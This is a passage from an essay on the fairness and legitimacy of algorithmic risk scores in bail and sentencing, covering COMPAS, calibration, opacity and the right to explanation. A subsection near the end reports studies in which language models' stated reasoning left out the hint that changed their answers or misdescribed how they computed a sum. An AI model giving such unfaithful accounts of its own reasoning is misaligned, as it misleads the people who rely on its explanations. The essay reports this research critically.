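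Algebra shows why the conditions conflict. Let p be a group's reoffending rate, x the average score of its members who don't reoffend, and y the average score of those who do. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). In Group A, where p is 50%, x must equal 1 − y. In Group B, where p is 30%, x must equal three-sevenths of 1 − y. If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations hold only when x is 0 and y is 1, which means the tool gives every future reoffender a score of 100% and everyone else 0%.

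The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool that nearly meets all three must be close to one of these two cases. The theorem doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's private estimates of risk as much as to software, and the conflict would have remained without COMPAS.

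### Which measure matters

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that fairness requires only one of the proposed statistical measures, calibration within groups. If the same score meant a higher risk for one group than for another, people with that score would be treated differently because of their group. Hedden's argument uses artificial groups, people in room A and people in room B.

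Error rates can differ greatly between two groups even when a forecaster uses the best possible information and applies one rule to everyone. Suppose there are 100 people in each of two rooms, and each person tosses a coin once. In room A, 80 of the coins have a 70% chance of landing heads and 20 have a 30% chance. In room B, the numbers are reversed. A forecaster who knows every coin's bias predicts heads for the 70% coins and tails for the rest. On average, 38 people in room A get tails, and the forecaster wrongly predicts heads for 24 of them, or 63%. In room B, 62 people get tails, and the forecaster wrongly predicts heads for 6 of them, or 10%. Despite this difference, it is hard to say that anyone in room A has been wronged.

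Race is not like being in a room, however, and some philosophers think fairness depends on how a group came to have its higher rate. Lily Hu raised a problem with the measure itself in 2025, arguing that a score calibrated for Black and white people won't be calibrated for every other group they belong to unless it is perfectly accurate. In Broward County, for example, Black and white defendants with high COMPAS scores reoffended at roughly the same rate, but ProPublica found that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women.

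A court makes a moral judgment when it decides how many people it is willing to hold wrongly to avoid releasing one who reoffends. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman thinks fairness requires the court to weigh these two mistakes the same way for every group. In Broward, the tool wrongly marked about 1.5 people as high risk for every reoffender it missed among Black defendants, and about 0.8 among white defendants. It looks as though wrongly marking a defendant mattered less when the defendant was Black.

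But the coin forecaster made 24 false predictions of heads and 6 of tails in room A, and the reverse in room B, without valuing anyone less. Different underlying rates alone can produce different error ratios, so Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a sign of unfairness but not as proof. In the earlier example, groups A and B each have one person wrongly marked for every missed reoffender, so her measure would give no reason to suspect that tool, even though its false positive rates are 40% and 17%.

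Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and their co-authors focus on the cut-off. Huq, who worked with them, explains in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019) that unequal false positive rates result from applying one cut-off to groups with different spreads of risk. A court can equalise the rates by using separate cut-offs, but it may then release a Black defendant and hold a white defendant who is equally likely to reoffend. This may also harm Black residents, because most crime is committed against people of the offender's own race, and they would suffer much of the crime committed by the riskier Black defendants whom the court released.

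Huq doesn't think a single cut-off is always right, though. He objects to judging tools by false positives because officials can't know, when they decide, which of the people marked as high risk would not have reoffended. More importantly, jailing someone who would have reoffended can also take a parent from a child and strengthen the public's association of Black people with crime. He would ask whether a tool harms the racial minority more than it benefits them, including through its long-run effects on racial stratification (the ranking of racial groups in society).

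Suppose jailing a defendant does 40 units of harm and a new offence would do 100. Jailing prevents more harm than it causes if the risk of a new offence is above 40%. If jailing a Black defendant does another 10 units of harm to a neighbourhood that has already lost many residents to prison, the cut-off for Black defendants should be 50%. For an offence that does 2,000 units of harm, the two cut-offs would be 2% and 2.5%, so the extra harm hardly matters. This is roughly why Huq accepts a single cut-off for serious crimes but thinks lesser ones may call for two. His test fits an outcome-based account well, but it is hard to apply. A county would need to estimate a tool's effects on families and neighbourhoods over many years, which ordinary validation doesn't measure.

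In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Zhang starts from relational equality, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that equality means that people can deal with one another as equals. This requires access to certain basics, such as housing, an education and a vote, but not equal shares of everything. Zhang argues that equal error rates would not secure this kind of equality. Even if a tool had a 20% false positive rate for both races, the resulting detentions would do more damage in Black neighbourhoods where many people are already locked up. Zhang therefore thinks that courts using these tools should lower the risk scores of Black defendants, though abolishing pretrial detention might be fairer still.

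Lowering the scores would make a 5 stand for different risks in the two groups. A court could get the same result by leaving the scores alone and using a more lenient cut-off for Black defendants, which would at least keep the forecast separate from the policy. Either way, the court would treat defendants with the same forecast differently by race. Zhang accepts this because, on the relational view, what matters is the effect on people's standing in society.

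### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

More recent proposals try to make the conflict manageable. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose giving up exact equality between groups. They assign one weight to each missed reoffender and another to each person wrongly marked as high risk, then look for the tool with the lowest weighted total of errors. The share of reoffenders missed may differ between groups only by a small amount, such as five percentage points. COMPAS would exceed that limit, since it missed 28% of Black reoffenders and 48% of white ones.

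The tolerance makes a workable tool easier to find, and designers who use the method have to state how bad they think each mistake is. But the method doesn't limit differences in false positive rates. The tool in the earlier example misses 40% of reoffenders in both groups, so it would meet the requirement exactly, even though it wrongly marks 40% of one group's non-reoffenders and 17% of the other's. The method wouldn't have satisfied the people angry about COMPAS, most of whom objected to false positives.

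In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) argues that a scoring procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictive values are equal across groups, and he denies that there are several valid measures of procedural fairness. By "procedural" he means how the scoring treats people, not whether they can see or challenge it. He adds two requirements of distributive justice: the burdens on individuals must be proportionate, and the practice must be compatible with a just distribution of benefits and burdens across society.

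This would settle the argument between the journalists and the company mostly in the company's favour, since predictive values of 63% and 59% are close. But it wouldn't settle whether Broward County should have used COMPAS. People who object to the false positive rates could make the same complaint in terms of distributive justice, and would again need to say how much inequality is too much.

### Choosing a measure

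ProPublica and Northpointe could look at the same results and disagree about whether COMPAS was fair. More data would not have settled the disagreement, because statistics about a tool's output can't show which statistic ought to count. Someone has to choose the measure, and that choice affects who goes to jail, so proceduralists ask who made it and how. They would say that a county can't make a tool legitimate just by showing that it scores well on a measure the vendor chose privately.

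An outcome theorist has a good answer to part of this, which is that the theorem applies to human judges too and so gives no reason to prefer them to risk tools. The theorist can also choose between measures by their consequences, as Huq does. On Arneson's view of procedures, a legislature should make the choice if legislatures tend to choose well, and a panel of experts should make it if experts would do better.

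Researchers can try to measure how bad each kind of mistake is. The legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Narayanan (2025) reports in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that they concluded even short periods in jail do grave harm, so detention is justified only for people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime. They found that no existing tool can identify such people. If they are right, people who argue about the racial balance of pretrial detention miss that most of it shouldn't happen at all.

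Surveys like this make the outcome theorist's position more practical, but someone must still decide whose answers count and whether to include the harm to families. People disagree about these choices for the same reasons they disagree about the measures. The outcome theorist can say there is a best answer and a court should act on it. A proceduralist will reply that a court needs a justification it can offer to people who reasonably favour a different answer, and that believing its own answer is best isn't enough.

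### What comparison leaves out

Narayanan, a computer scientist, thinks the debate has focused too much on comparing groups. He asks whether it would have been just to use COMPAS if the journalists had found no racial disparity in it. Holding people for what they might do raises the question of whether the state is respecting them as responsible agents. A defendant may also be unable to understand or challenge the score. Both objections concern what the state owes any defendant, so they would remain even if it treated every group equally badly.

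Equal error rates can't be enough to make a tool legitimate, even if they are necessary. A court that tossed a fair coin for each defendant would wrongly mark about half the non-reoffenders in every group as high risk and miss about half the reoffenders. Its error rates would be equal across groups, but few people would think it had a right to jail people on the basis of a coin toss.

Narayanan suggests several reasons why comparing groups became the dominant approach. It gives computer scientists a clean mathematical problem and lawyers a connection to existing discrimination law. Unequal treatment also provokes the public more readily than a missing right of appeal. The approach also let companies pass "bias audits" without showing that their products worked. He says vendors of hiring software have advertised such audits, but he knows of none who let independent researchers test whether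 the software predicts job performance. In his experience, getting organisations to fix statistical disparities has been much easier than getting them to provide explanations and appeals, which cost money to staff.

His evidence is mostly examples and his own years in the field. It better supports the claim that procedural protections have been neglected than the claim that interest in group fairness caused the neglect. He credits the fairness movement with getting some harmful systems changed and regards unequal error rates as a useful warning sign. But he is right that comparing error rates doesn't address the individual's complaint. If Boone County scored Owen with COMPAS and proved that the tool's errors fell evenly by race, he still wouldn't know why the county expected him to miss court, or what he could say to change its assessment.

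## The view that people are owed reasons they can understand

If Boone County scored Owen with COMPAS, several different things could prevent him from learning why he scored as he did. Opacity means that the people affected can't find out how a tool produced a score, or what part the score played in the decision. The philosophers Purves and Davis, in *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, describe four sources of it:

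| Source of opacity | What prevents people from understanding the score |
| --- | --- |
| Proprietary | A company keeps the formula secret to protect its business |
| Technical | Most people lack the training in statistics or programming to follow the formula |
| Fundamental | The software worked out its own method from data, and even experts can't put that method into terms a person could grasp |
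| Implementation | Officials don't disclose that they used a score, or how much it counted |

A legislature could end proprietary and implementation opacity by requiring disclosure. Technical opacity is harder to remove, because people who lack the training to read a formula still won't understand it after it is published. Disclosure alone does not reduce fundamental opacity.

The PSA has little of the first three kinds of opacity, since its points table is public and short. Owen could still face implementation opacity if the judge didn't say how much the release grid had mattered. With COMPAS, the main obstacle is proprietary opacity. Purves and Davis mention a New York prisoner who was refused parole after a significant error in the data behind his score. He couldn't see the formula, so he couldn't prove that the error had changed the result.

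### Reasons for the person scored

In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, officials arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge, put him through proceedings whose rules he never learns, and execute him. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) uses the story to show what people lose when an institution is opaque. Josef K. can't adjust his conduct to the rules, point out a mistake or argue for different rules. Vredenburgh calls these abilities "informed self-advocacy".

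She starts from a general account of rights, on which people have a right to a protection if it guards a weighty and widespread interest against a real threat, no alternative guards that interest equally well, and the burden is tolerable for everyone. She argues that informed self-advocacy is a weighty interest wherever an institution has power over people who can't avoid it. Criminal courts are a clear case, since punishment is legitimate only if people had a fair chance to obey the law. Because opaque decisions threaten this interest and explanations protect it, she concludes that people have a right to explanations unless providing them is too burdensome.

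One objection is that people need only evidence of unfairness, which is often easier to get than an explanation. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, used the test result to file a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and they would have to know why employers thought the test was relevant to the job before they could see that anything was wrong.

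People need different explanations for different purposes. To challenge his score, Owen needs to know the rule behind it and the main reasons for that rule, such as why being under 23 adds two points. To plan, he needs to know how he could improve his score. The PSA's table is less useful for planning, because Owen can come to court in future but can't erase a conviction or make himself older. The argument from planning is therefore weaker for risk tools than for credit scores, which people can improve by repaying debts. The stronger reason to explain a risk score is that the explanation helps people find mistakes and object to bad rules.

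Vredenburgh acknowledges that a short explanation may leave out something that mattered, a full one may be useless to anyone but a specialist, and a personal one for every defendant would be expensive. She proposes that institutions provide a general description of their rules, along with experts who help people use it for free, much as legal aid lawyers and welfare caseworkers do now.

Vredenburgh gives the example of an Australian scheme that sent people mistaken notices of welfare debts. The scheme assumed that each person's income was spread evenly over the year, which is false for anyone with seasonal work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct their own cases without seeing the detailed calculations. Some tools may be too complex even for a general description. She thinks the right to explanation rules these out when the stakes are high, the institution imposes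 harms, and people have no chance to understand how to follow its rules. Pretrial detention is a high-stakes harm, so her view leaves little room for a tool that nobody can explain to the people it helps to detain.

### Reasons for the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, thinks that institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person scored. His argument has four premises:

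1. Software that helps to decide what happens to people gives some people new or greater power over others.
2. Good results aren't normally enough to make that power permissible. The people who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have the community's authorisation.
3. They meet these conditions only if reasonably competent members of the community can find out that they do.
4. Nobody can find this out unless those in power can explain how they make decisions, including how their software contributes.

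The third premise, the publicity requirement, is that members of a community must be able to tell whether they are being governed legitimately. Together, the four premises imply that opaque tools undermine legitimacy.

COMPAS illustrates the first premise. Lazar points out that an individual could once influence bail decisions in many places at once only through legislatures and courts. The head of the company behind COMPAS can now do so by telling engineers to prefer one measure of fairness to another. The second premise contradicts Arneson's view that only results matter. Lazar thinks that even a wise and kind dictator wrongs people by ruling them without their authorisation, though he allows that an important enough goal can sometimes override this objection.

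To support the third premise, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. A stranger then orders you to pick up some litter and claims to be a constable. The stranger is telling the truth but can't prove it, and Lazar thinks you have no more reason to obey than if the claim were false. In his view, the town failed to give the constables authority because it appointed them in secret. He adds that people can't hold officials to limits if they can't tell whether the officials are keeping to them.

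The duty Lazar describes is owed to the community, so an explanation of the whole system can satisfy it. The explanation should show which rules the tool applies, what data it uses, whether changing only a defendant's race would change the score, and who authorised each step. Where secrecy is necessary, officials may explain the system to the public's representatives instead. They could then meet the duty by letting a committee of legislators examine a tool in private, even if Owen learned nothing about his own score. Owen would still have a complaint under Vredenburgh's argument. Lazar regards the two arguments as complementary, and a court that accepted both would have to explain the system to the public and the rules to Owen.

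Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, denies that people must be able to know whether an institution is legitimate. He argues that extreme injustice makes an institution illegitimate, and that people of ordinary ability sometimes can't recognise extreme injustice, so they sometimes can't tell whether an institution is legitimate. Many members of past societies built on slavery or colonial exploitation, for example, could not see what was wrong with them. He also points out that calling a government illegitimate is a way to criticise it. If legitimacy depended on what people could know, a government that had thoroughly misled its citizens could not be criticised in this way.

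If Brinkmann is right, outcome theorists no longer have to answer the common complaint that ordinary people can't tell whether an institution produces the best available results. His argument has less force against Lazar's view, which separates the justice of a decision from its procedure and authorisation and applies the publicity requirement only to the last two. Hidden injustice therefore doesn't refute that requirement. Brinkmann's examples also involve ignorance that comes from prejudice or from the difficulty of the facts, whereas a company that keeps a formula secret creates ignorance it could end by disclosing the formula. Even if people sometimes can't know whether an institution is legitimate, that gives courts no reason to make it harder to find out.

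### Reasons to trust a court

Purves and Davis base their argument on trust. The state has a monopoly on force, so citizens have to depend on police and courts for security and justice whether or not they trust them. On their account, an institution fully deserves trust if it is competent, its structure ensures that officials do what citizens count on them to do, and it gives citizens adequate reason to believe both.

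Purves and Davis illustrate the role of structure with the Rampart scandal, in which as many as 70 Los Angeles police officers were implicated in crimes that included stealing cocaine from evidence lockers. An internal inquiry found inadequate supervision. They argue that this weakness would have made the department less trustworthy even if no officer had taken advantage of it.

Opacity can do similar damage even when a tool is fair and more accurate than the officials it guides. A court that can't show how its tool works can't rule out hidden discrimination, for instance from training on biased arrest records. Black Americans, who have historical reasons to suspect discrimination, would then lack adequate reason to trust the court, even if the suspicion were false.

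Purves and Davis link trustworthiness to legitimacy in two ways. First, distrust lowers perceived legitimacy, and people who don't see the police as legitimate are less likely to obey the law or ask for help. An outcome theorist could accept this point, since it concerns the effects of opacity. Second, Purves and Davis make the moral claim that trustworthiness is part of what gives an institution the right to enforce its decisions, and they think several theories of legitimacy support this claim. For example, if legitimacy depends on what rational people would agree to, an untrustworthy state would lack it, because rational people wouldn't agree to give such a state power.

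But courts might be able to show that they deserve trust without explaining anything to defendants. Independent auditors could compare a tool's results across groups and publish what they found. Purves and Davis reply that results don't reveal everything about how a tool treats people. They borrow an example from Hellman in which Black pupils leave school early because their schools are worse, and a tool treats leaving school early as a sign of risk. The tool may be accurate, but it uses an earlier injustice as grounds for worse treatment. An auditor who didn't know which facts the tool counted could miss this.

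This is a good reason to let auditors examine the formula, as Purves and Davis recommend. It is a weaker reason to explain individual scores, because an auditor can find the problem without the defendant knowing anything about it. In the earlier example, independent testers had found a secret formula accurate and fair for years. Purves and Davis could still object if the testers had seen only its results. Much of the argument from trust would no longer apply if the testers had also examined the formula and reported publicly that it was sound, though Vredenburgh's complaint on Owen's behalf would remain.

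### Reasons from someone who answers for the decision

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas responds to Volokh's test of judging software by its output. He thinks the point of requiring officials' decisions to match the law is to respect people's ability to weigh reasons and choose what to do. If so, how officials reach a decision also matters. He argues that a court that replaced its judges with software would lose three things, even if the software's decisions were correct.

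For Tasioulas, explainability requires that a satisfactory explanation be available and that ordinary people can follow it. The explanation must also justify the decision. He describes software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture. It was usually right, but snow isn't a reason to call an animal a wolf. The stated reasons must also be the ones that produced the decision. Volokh would accept software that gave good supporting arguments, however it had reached the answer. Tasioulas calls such arguments "fool's gold" because the person judged wants to know that the law brought about the decision, not that someone could defend it afterwards.

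The court would also lose answerability. A judge commits to a decision and takes responsibility for it, and Tasioulas thinks even people who lose their cases can value this. Software can't make such a commitment. The people who designed it or chose to use it are responsible for the system as a whole, but none of them has considered this defendant and decided what should happen to him.

Reciprocity, as Tasioulas uses the term, depends on citizens and judges both being able to reason about the law. Citizens use the law to decide how to act, and judges use the same law to assess what they did. At a trial, each side can put arguments to the judge, who shows in the ruling that he or she has considered them. Tasioulas compares this with Plato's doctor who discusses an illness with the patient, unlike one who gives orders and moves on to the next patient.

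Tasioulas is writing about software that replaces judges, so his argument applies only in part to Owen, whose judge can hear him, depart from the PSA and give reasons. The argument is stronger if the judge follows the grid automatically, and strongest in cases like Calvin Alexander's in Louisiana, where a TIGER rating alone ruled out a parole hearing. Legislators can answer for the law, but no official weighed Alexander's classes and clean disciplinary record and decided to refuse him.

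Tasioulas thinks courts should consider each proposed use separately, and he doesn't claim that these losses always outweigh better results. An outcome theorist could therefore agree that answerability has some value and still prefer software that wrongly jailed far fewer people. A proceduralist who rejected that software would have to argue that answerability justifies the wrongful detentions the software would prevent, which is much harder to defend than the claim that answerability has some value.

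### Are judges any less opaque?

Human judges don't always know why they decide as they do. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that critics of opaque software hold it to a standard that people don't meet. Officials who assess the risk of reoffending rely heavily on hunches and first impressions, and people often invent reasons afterwards without realising it. Yet we usually accept a few sensible sentences from a human official as an explanation. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they think software should have to give the same kind of reasons as a person rather than an account of its inner workings.

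Chiao reaches a similar conclusion from his comparative test. In his view, worries about transparency apply at least as strongly to how criminal courts already work. If a county rejects an opaque tool and returns to judges who rely on unexplained impressions, defendants may understand no more than they would have with the tool.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard. They discuss the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. A faulty sensor had given the plane's control software the wrong angle, and the software pushed the nose down. Investigators had to look at the software's inner workings to find the flaw, which was a design that relied on a single sensor. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply, the sort of reason a human pilot might give, wouldn't have revealed that flaw.

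People can examine software more closely than a judge's brain, and they can choose how to build it. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that people therefore have more responsibility for what software does. They conclude that software should be held to a higher standard by default, though other considerations can override this.

The Boeing case is good evidence that engineers need access to a system's design, but it doesn't establish that passengers or defendants are owed an explanation of it. An outcome theorist would also want investigators to find a fault that kills people. The appeal to responsibility better supports the view that people are owed an explanation. The scale of risk tools strengthens that appeal, because a bad rule in a widely used tool affects more people than one judge's odd habit does.

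Lazar argues instead that explaining an official decision doesn't require knowing the decision-maker's private motives. A court can say what procedure it followed, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar cases alike and who had authority to decide. It can ask the same questions about a tool.

An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog likewise argues that agencies using AI should explain decisions to the standard that already applies to humans. The agency would remain fully responsible for the decision, and people could question it in ordinary language. This avoids a double standard but is still demanding. If a judge detained Owen because he had scored 4 for missing court, citing the software would be no better than citing a feeling about him. The judge would have to say what the score was based on and why it justified detention.

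### Does explanation cost accuracy?

Procedural and outcome-based accounts would conflict most if courts had to choose between a tool they could explain and one that made fewer mistakes. Zerilli and colleagues wrote in 2018 that models people can inspect tend to perform worse than deep neural networks, software that learns through many layers of simple connected units. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that this is often untrue of the data courts use. Complex models have a clear advantage with images and speech, but a well-built simple model often does just as well with a short list of meaningful facts, such as age and past convictions.

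Her best-known example uses the Broward County data from the COMPAS dispute. A computer searched for a short set of rules and found one that predicts a new arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. They were about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data, though COMPAS draws on a much longer questionnaire. In this case, secrecy did not lead to better predictions.

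Rudin also objects to keeping a complex model and adding a simpler one to explain it. If the simpler model always gave the same answers, the court could use it and discard the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it gives the wrong account for one defendant in ten, and defendants can't tell whether theirs is wrong. This objection counts against Vredenburgh's suggestion that simplified models are an easy way to describe the rules of complex ones, though she recognises the danger of "pseudo-explanations" that leave people with a false sense of understanding. For bail and sentencing, Rudin's proposal is safer, because the published rules are the ones that produce the score.

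A simple model won't match a complex one in every court. The algorithm in the New York bail simulation combined many decision trees (branching sequences of questions about a case), and replacing it with a points table might have lost some of the gain. A court would have to test both. If the complex model were much better, the philosophical disagreement would matter again. Arneson's standard would favour the complex model, while Vredenburgh would have to decide whether explanation was worth the lost accuracy.

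In medicine, most patients would take a drug that works better over one whose workings doctors understand. Lazar replies that researchers can test drugs in controlled trials, and that patients usually have good reason to trust doctors, who share their interest in getting better. Courts rarely test tools in controlled trials and can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Defendants also have less reason for trust, because they want to go home and the prosecutor may want them kept in jail. Better testing would weaken Lazar's point about trials, but it wouldn't align the interests of defendants and prosecutors.

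A simple model can also be easy to understand but hard to justify. Rudin's rules classify a 19-year-old man with no record as a likely reoffender because of his age and sex. He would understand the reason but might think it a bad one. Publishing the rule lets him and others object to it, which they couldn't do if the formula were secret.

### Reasons written by language models

A court that found it too expensive to explain every score could have a language model write each defendant a few clear paragraphs at almost no cost. This seems to solve Vredenburgh's problem of cost, but the explanations may have little to do with what produced the scores, even when they are fluent.

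Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used multiple-choice questions to test whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They asked each question with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In most cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had changed it.

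In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal calculation Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One part estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. The model's answer was correct, but its explanation didn't match this calculation. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the one.

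Newer models have replaced both of these, so the exact rates may no longer hold. The results still show that an explanation isn't necessarily true just because it is sensible and the answer is correct. Tasioulas had this problem in mind when he wrote about fool's gold. The problem is worse when one system produces the score and a separate language model writes the reasons, because the language model may have no access to how the scoring system works.

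Not everyone thinks the gap matters. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that people need to be shown why a decision is correct, and that this serves fairness, trust and the ability to challenge decisions better than transparency about how an algorithm works. On this view, a language model could give Owen satisfactory reasons even if those reasons had played no part in producing his score. Zerilli and colleagues' argument lends some support to this view, since human officials also make up reasons after they decide.

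This is more plausible for legal rulings than for forecasts. If a model produces an argument that a statute covers a certain act, a lawyer can check the argument against the statute, whatever its source. But a statement that Owen is likely to miss court is correct only if people like him miss court at a certain rate, and the evidence for that is the data and method behind the score. A persuasive paragraph about his unstable life would add nothing to that evidence and could mislead him. If it attributed the score to his housing when the score depended on last year's missed court date, he might spend his hearing arguing about the wrong thing.

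A language model could still help with the PSA by explaining the nine facts in plain words or in Owen's first language, and anyone could check its explanation against the points table. Owen's lawyer could not check an explanation of a secret formula this way. The lawyer might ask the county to run the tool again without the fact cited as the reason for the score, to see whether the score changes. Even then, the useful evidence would come from the tool rather than the explanation, and the county would have to allow the test.

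## The view that each person must be judged as an individual

Even a perfect explanation of Owen's risk score for missing court would be mostly about other people, because the score summarises how people with similar records behaved. Most defendants with the same score turn up, but it can't show whether Owen will. Yet he is the one who must attend the weekly check-ins, or go to jail if the judge detains him. Eric Loomis raised a similar complaint in Wisconsin when he claimed a right to an individualised sentence.

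Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, separates this problem from bias and inaccuracy, which better data might reduce. However good the data, the county still treats the share of people with Owen's features who missed court as his own chance of missing court.

Judges have sometimes rejected such reasoning. In one case that Jorgensen discusses, a court convicted Charles Shonubi of smuggling heroin on eight trips. Prosecutors estimated the total he had carried from the average amounts officers had seized from other smugglers at the same airport. The appeal court sent the case back for resentencing because these figures were about drug trafficking in general and not about Shonubi.

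### What the right protects

It is unclear what treating someone as an individual requires. It can't just mean more personalised treatment, because a tool with a hundred inputs can sort people more finely than most judges would. The philosopher Antony Duff argues that respect for citizens forbids officials to treat anyone as dangerous until that person's own criminal conduct has shown that they are. Jorgensen finds this kind of answer plausible but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why it is wrong to use statistics to lengthen a convicted person's sentence.

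Her own answer is that people have a claim to a fair share of the law's benefits and burdens. Courts must be able to justify their procedures to each person affected, and lower crime across the county isn't enough to justify an extra burden on Owen. The burden must either result from something he responsibly did or bring him benefits that make up for it. Crimes by other 22-year-olds don't weaken his claim to a fair share.

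This view allows the use of statistics on three conditions. People must be able to control the facts that count against them. They must know which facts count, and roughly how, so that they can avoid those facts or campaign against their use. If a tool places unavoidable extra burdens on some people, its benefits to those people must outweigh the burdens.

The PSA does well on openness, but Owen's age alone is enough to raise his release level, and he can't control his age. His missed court date is easier to defend as an input, because most people can avoid missing court and know that they should. Jorgensen also excludes neighbourhood, income, education and previous contact with the police. She concludes that her conditions rule out the most common uses of these tools at bail. She thinks predictions might be acceptable against financial fraud, where extra scrutiny is little more than a nuisance.

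Jorgensen would still be concerned if a county used scores only to release people, because the benefit would go to people without the signs of disadvantage that raise a score. The people left in jail would be poorer and have less political influence, so pressure for further reform might fade.

Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, makes the related argument that punishment should respond to how people behave when they have the knowledge and resources to choose between real options. Some tools instead raise people's scores for parental neglect or for experiencing domestic violence.

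Limits like these could make risk tools much less accurate. Jorgensen cites tests in which a rule using only date of birth and number of past convictions did at least as well as COMPAS, so a tool that ignored age would lose one of its best predictors. She admits that the facts she permits may predict too little to be worth using. An outcome theorist would say that worse forecasts lead to more people being wrongly jailed or more victims of crime, and that these people are individuals too. Jorgensen answers that a general gain in safety can't compensate a particular person for losing a basic protection against the state.

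In *Beyond "Fairness"*, Sabera argues that these conditions are too weak. She holds that treating people as individuals means respecting their ability to make their own choices, including choices they haven't made yet. Owen could have come to court last year, so his missed court date meets the condition of control. But on Sabera's view, punishing him more because he might miss court again ignores his ability to do better. She therefore rejects predictions as grounds for punishment or policing, and would use algorithms only to study the causes of crime and shape long-term policy.

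This argument is strongest at sentencing, where extra months in prison are plainly punishment. A bail court isn't supposed to punish anyone, and it has to decide what happens to the defendant before trial. Sabera would allow preventive detention in rare cases of grave harm, if the suspicion rests on the person's own actions. Applied consistently, that rule would stop judges from detaining most people on a forecast, whether the forecast came from a tool or from the judge's own experience.

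### Which cases are alike

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, begin with the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. They think procedural justice requires this because decisions are otherwise arbitrary and unpredictable. They argue that a formula, although it looks ideal by this standard, falls short in a society with structural injustice, where ordinary rules and practices systematically disadvantage some groups.

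Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach give the example of a mortgage lender whose software accurately predicts who will default. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she couldn't find affordable childcare. Two others are a couple from a district with underfunded schools, where lenders once refused loans to Black residents. A fourth applicant is just as likely to default but has had none of these disadvantages. The software treats all four alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think this is a mistake, because injustice explains the risk only for the first three.

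The same thing can happen at bail. Suppose three other defendants have exactly Owen's record. Maria missed court because she had nobody to look after her child. Andre was convicted of an offence that police pursue in his neighbourhood but ignore elsewhere. Daniel knew about his hearing and could have attended, but went to a concert instead. The PSA puts all three on Release Level 3. It might pass validation, because Maria's lack of childcare both caused the missed date on her record and makes her likely to miss another.

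Chiao, by contrast, thinks bail law requires courts to treat people who pose the same risk in the same way, even if they pose it for different reasons. This is persuasive when a court is deciding whether a risk is too high, since an offender's hard life does not leave the victim any better off. But the reasons matter when the court decides what to do about the risk, because childcare would probably get Maria to court but would not help Daniel.

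Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach conclude that officials must deliberate before they rely on a score. In their view, an official who decides how to treat someone purely from a tool's output is negligent, even if the decision turns out to be right. Their questions for the lender also apply to Maria's judge, who would ask whether there are options besides the ones on the grid, whether a weekly check-in would burden Maria more than Daniel, and whether the judge's own biases might affect the comparison. When officials can't tell how far injustice has affected a person, they should give that person the benefit of the doubt and find out more.

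This is harder at bail than in lending, where the risk of being too generous is losing money. A judge who is too generous may expose someone else to harm. Deliberation also takes time, which Maria would spend in jail unless giving her the benefit of the doubt meant releasing her. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that avoiding large-scale injustice matters far more than speed, partly because hurried officials tend to have biases that match existing injustices. But slower officials may have the same biases, so the argument needs evidence that deliberation corrects a score more often than it makes the decision worse.

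In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) propose a more definite test, which evidence passes if it would still predict the outcome in a similar society without the relevant injustice. Camera footage of a burglary would pass because it would still help to identify the burglar, but an address that predicts crime only because of segregation and neglect would fail. When evidence fails the test, officials should be more cautious about using it to punish or detain people, but they have an extra reason to use it to help them. If defendants miss court because they are poor and have no childcare, a forecast that they will miss it is a better reason to provide childcare than to jail them.

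Loi and colleagues think the forecasts of COMPAS and the PSA depend on patterns that would probably disappear in a just society, and they mention address and employment among the inputs. The PSA uses neither, so whether it passes the test depends mainly on whether a criminal record would still predict offending in such a society, which is much harder to know. The test can also conflict with Jorgensen's conditions. Young people would probably offend more than older people even in a just society, so the test might allow Owen's age as evidence although he has no control over it.

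### What a sentence is for

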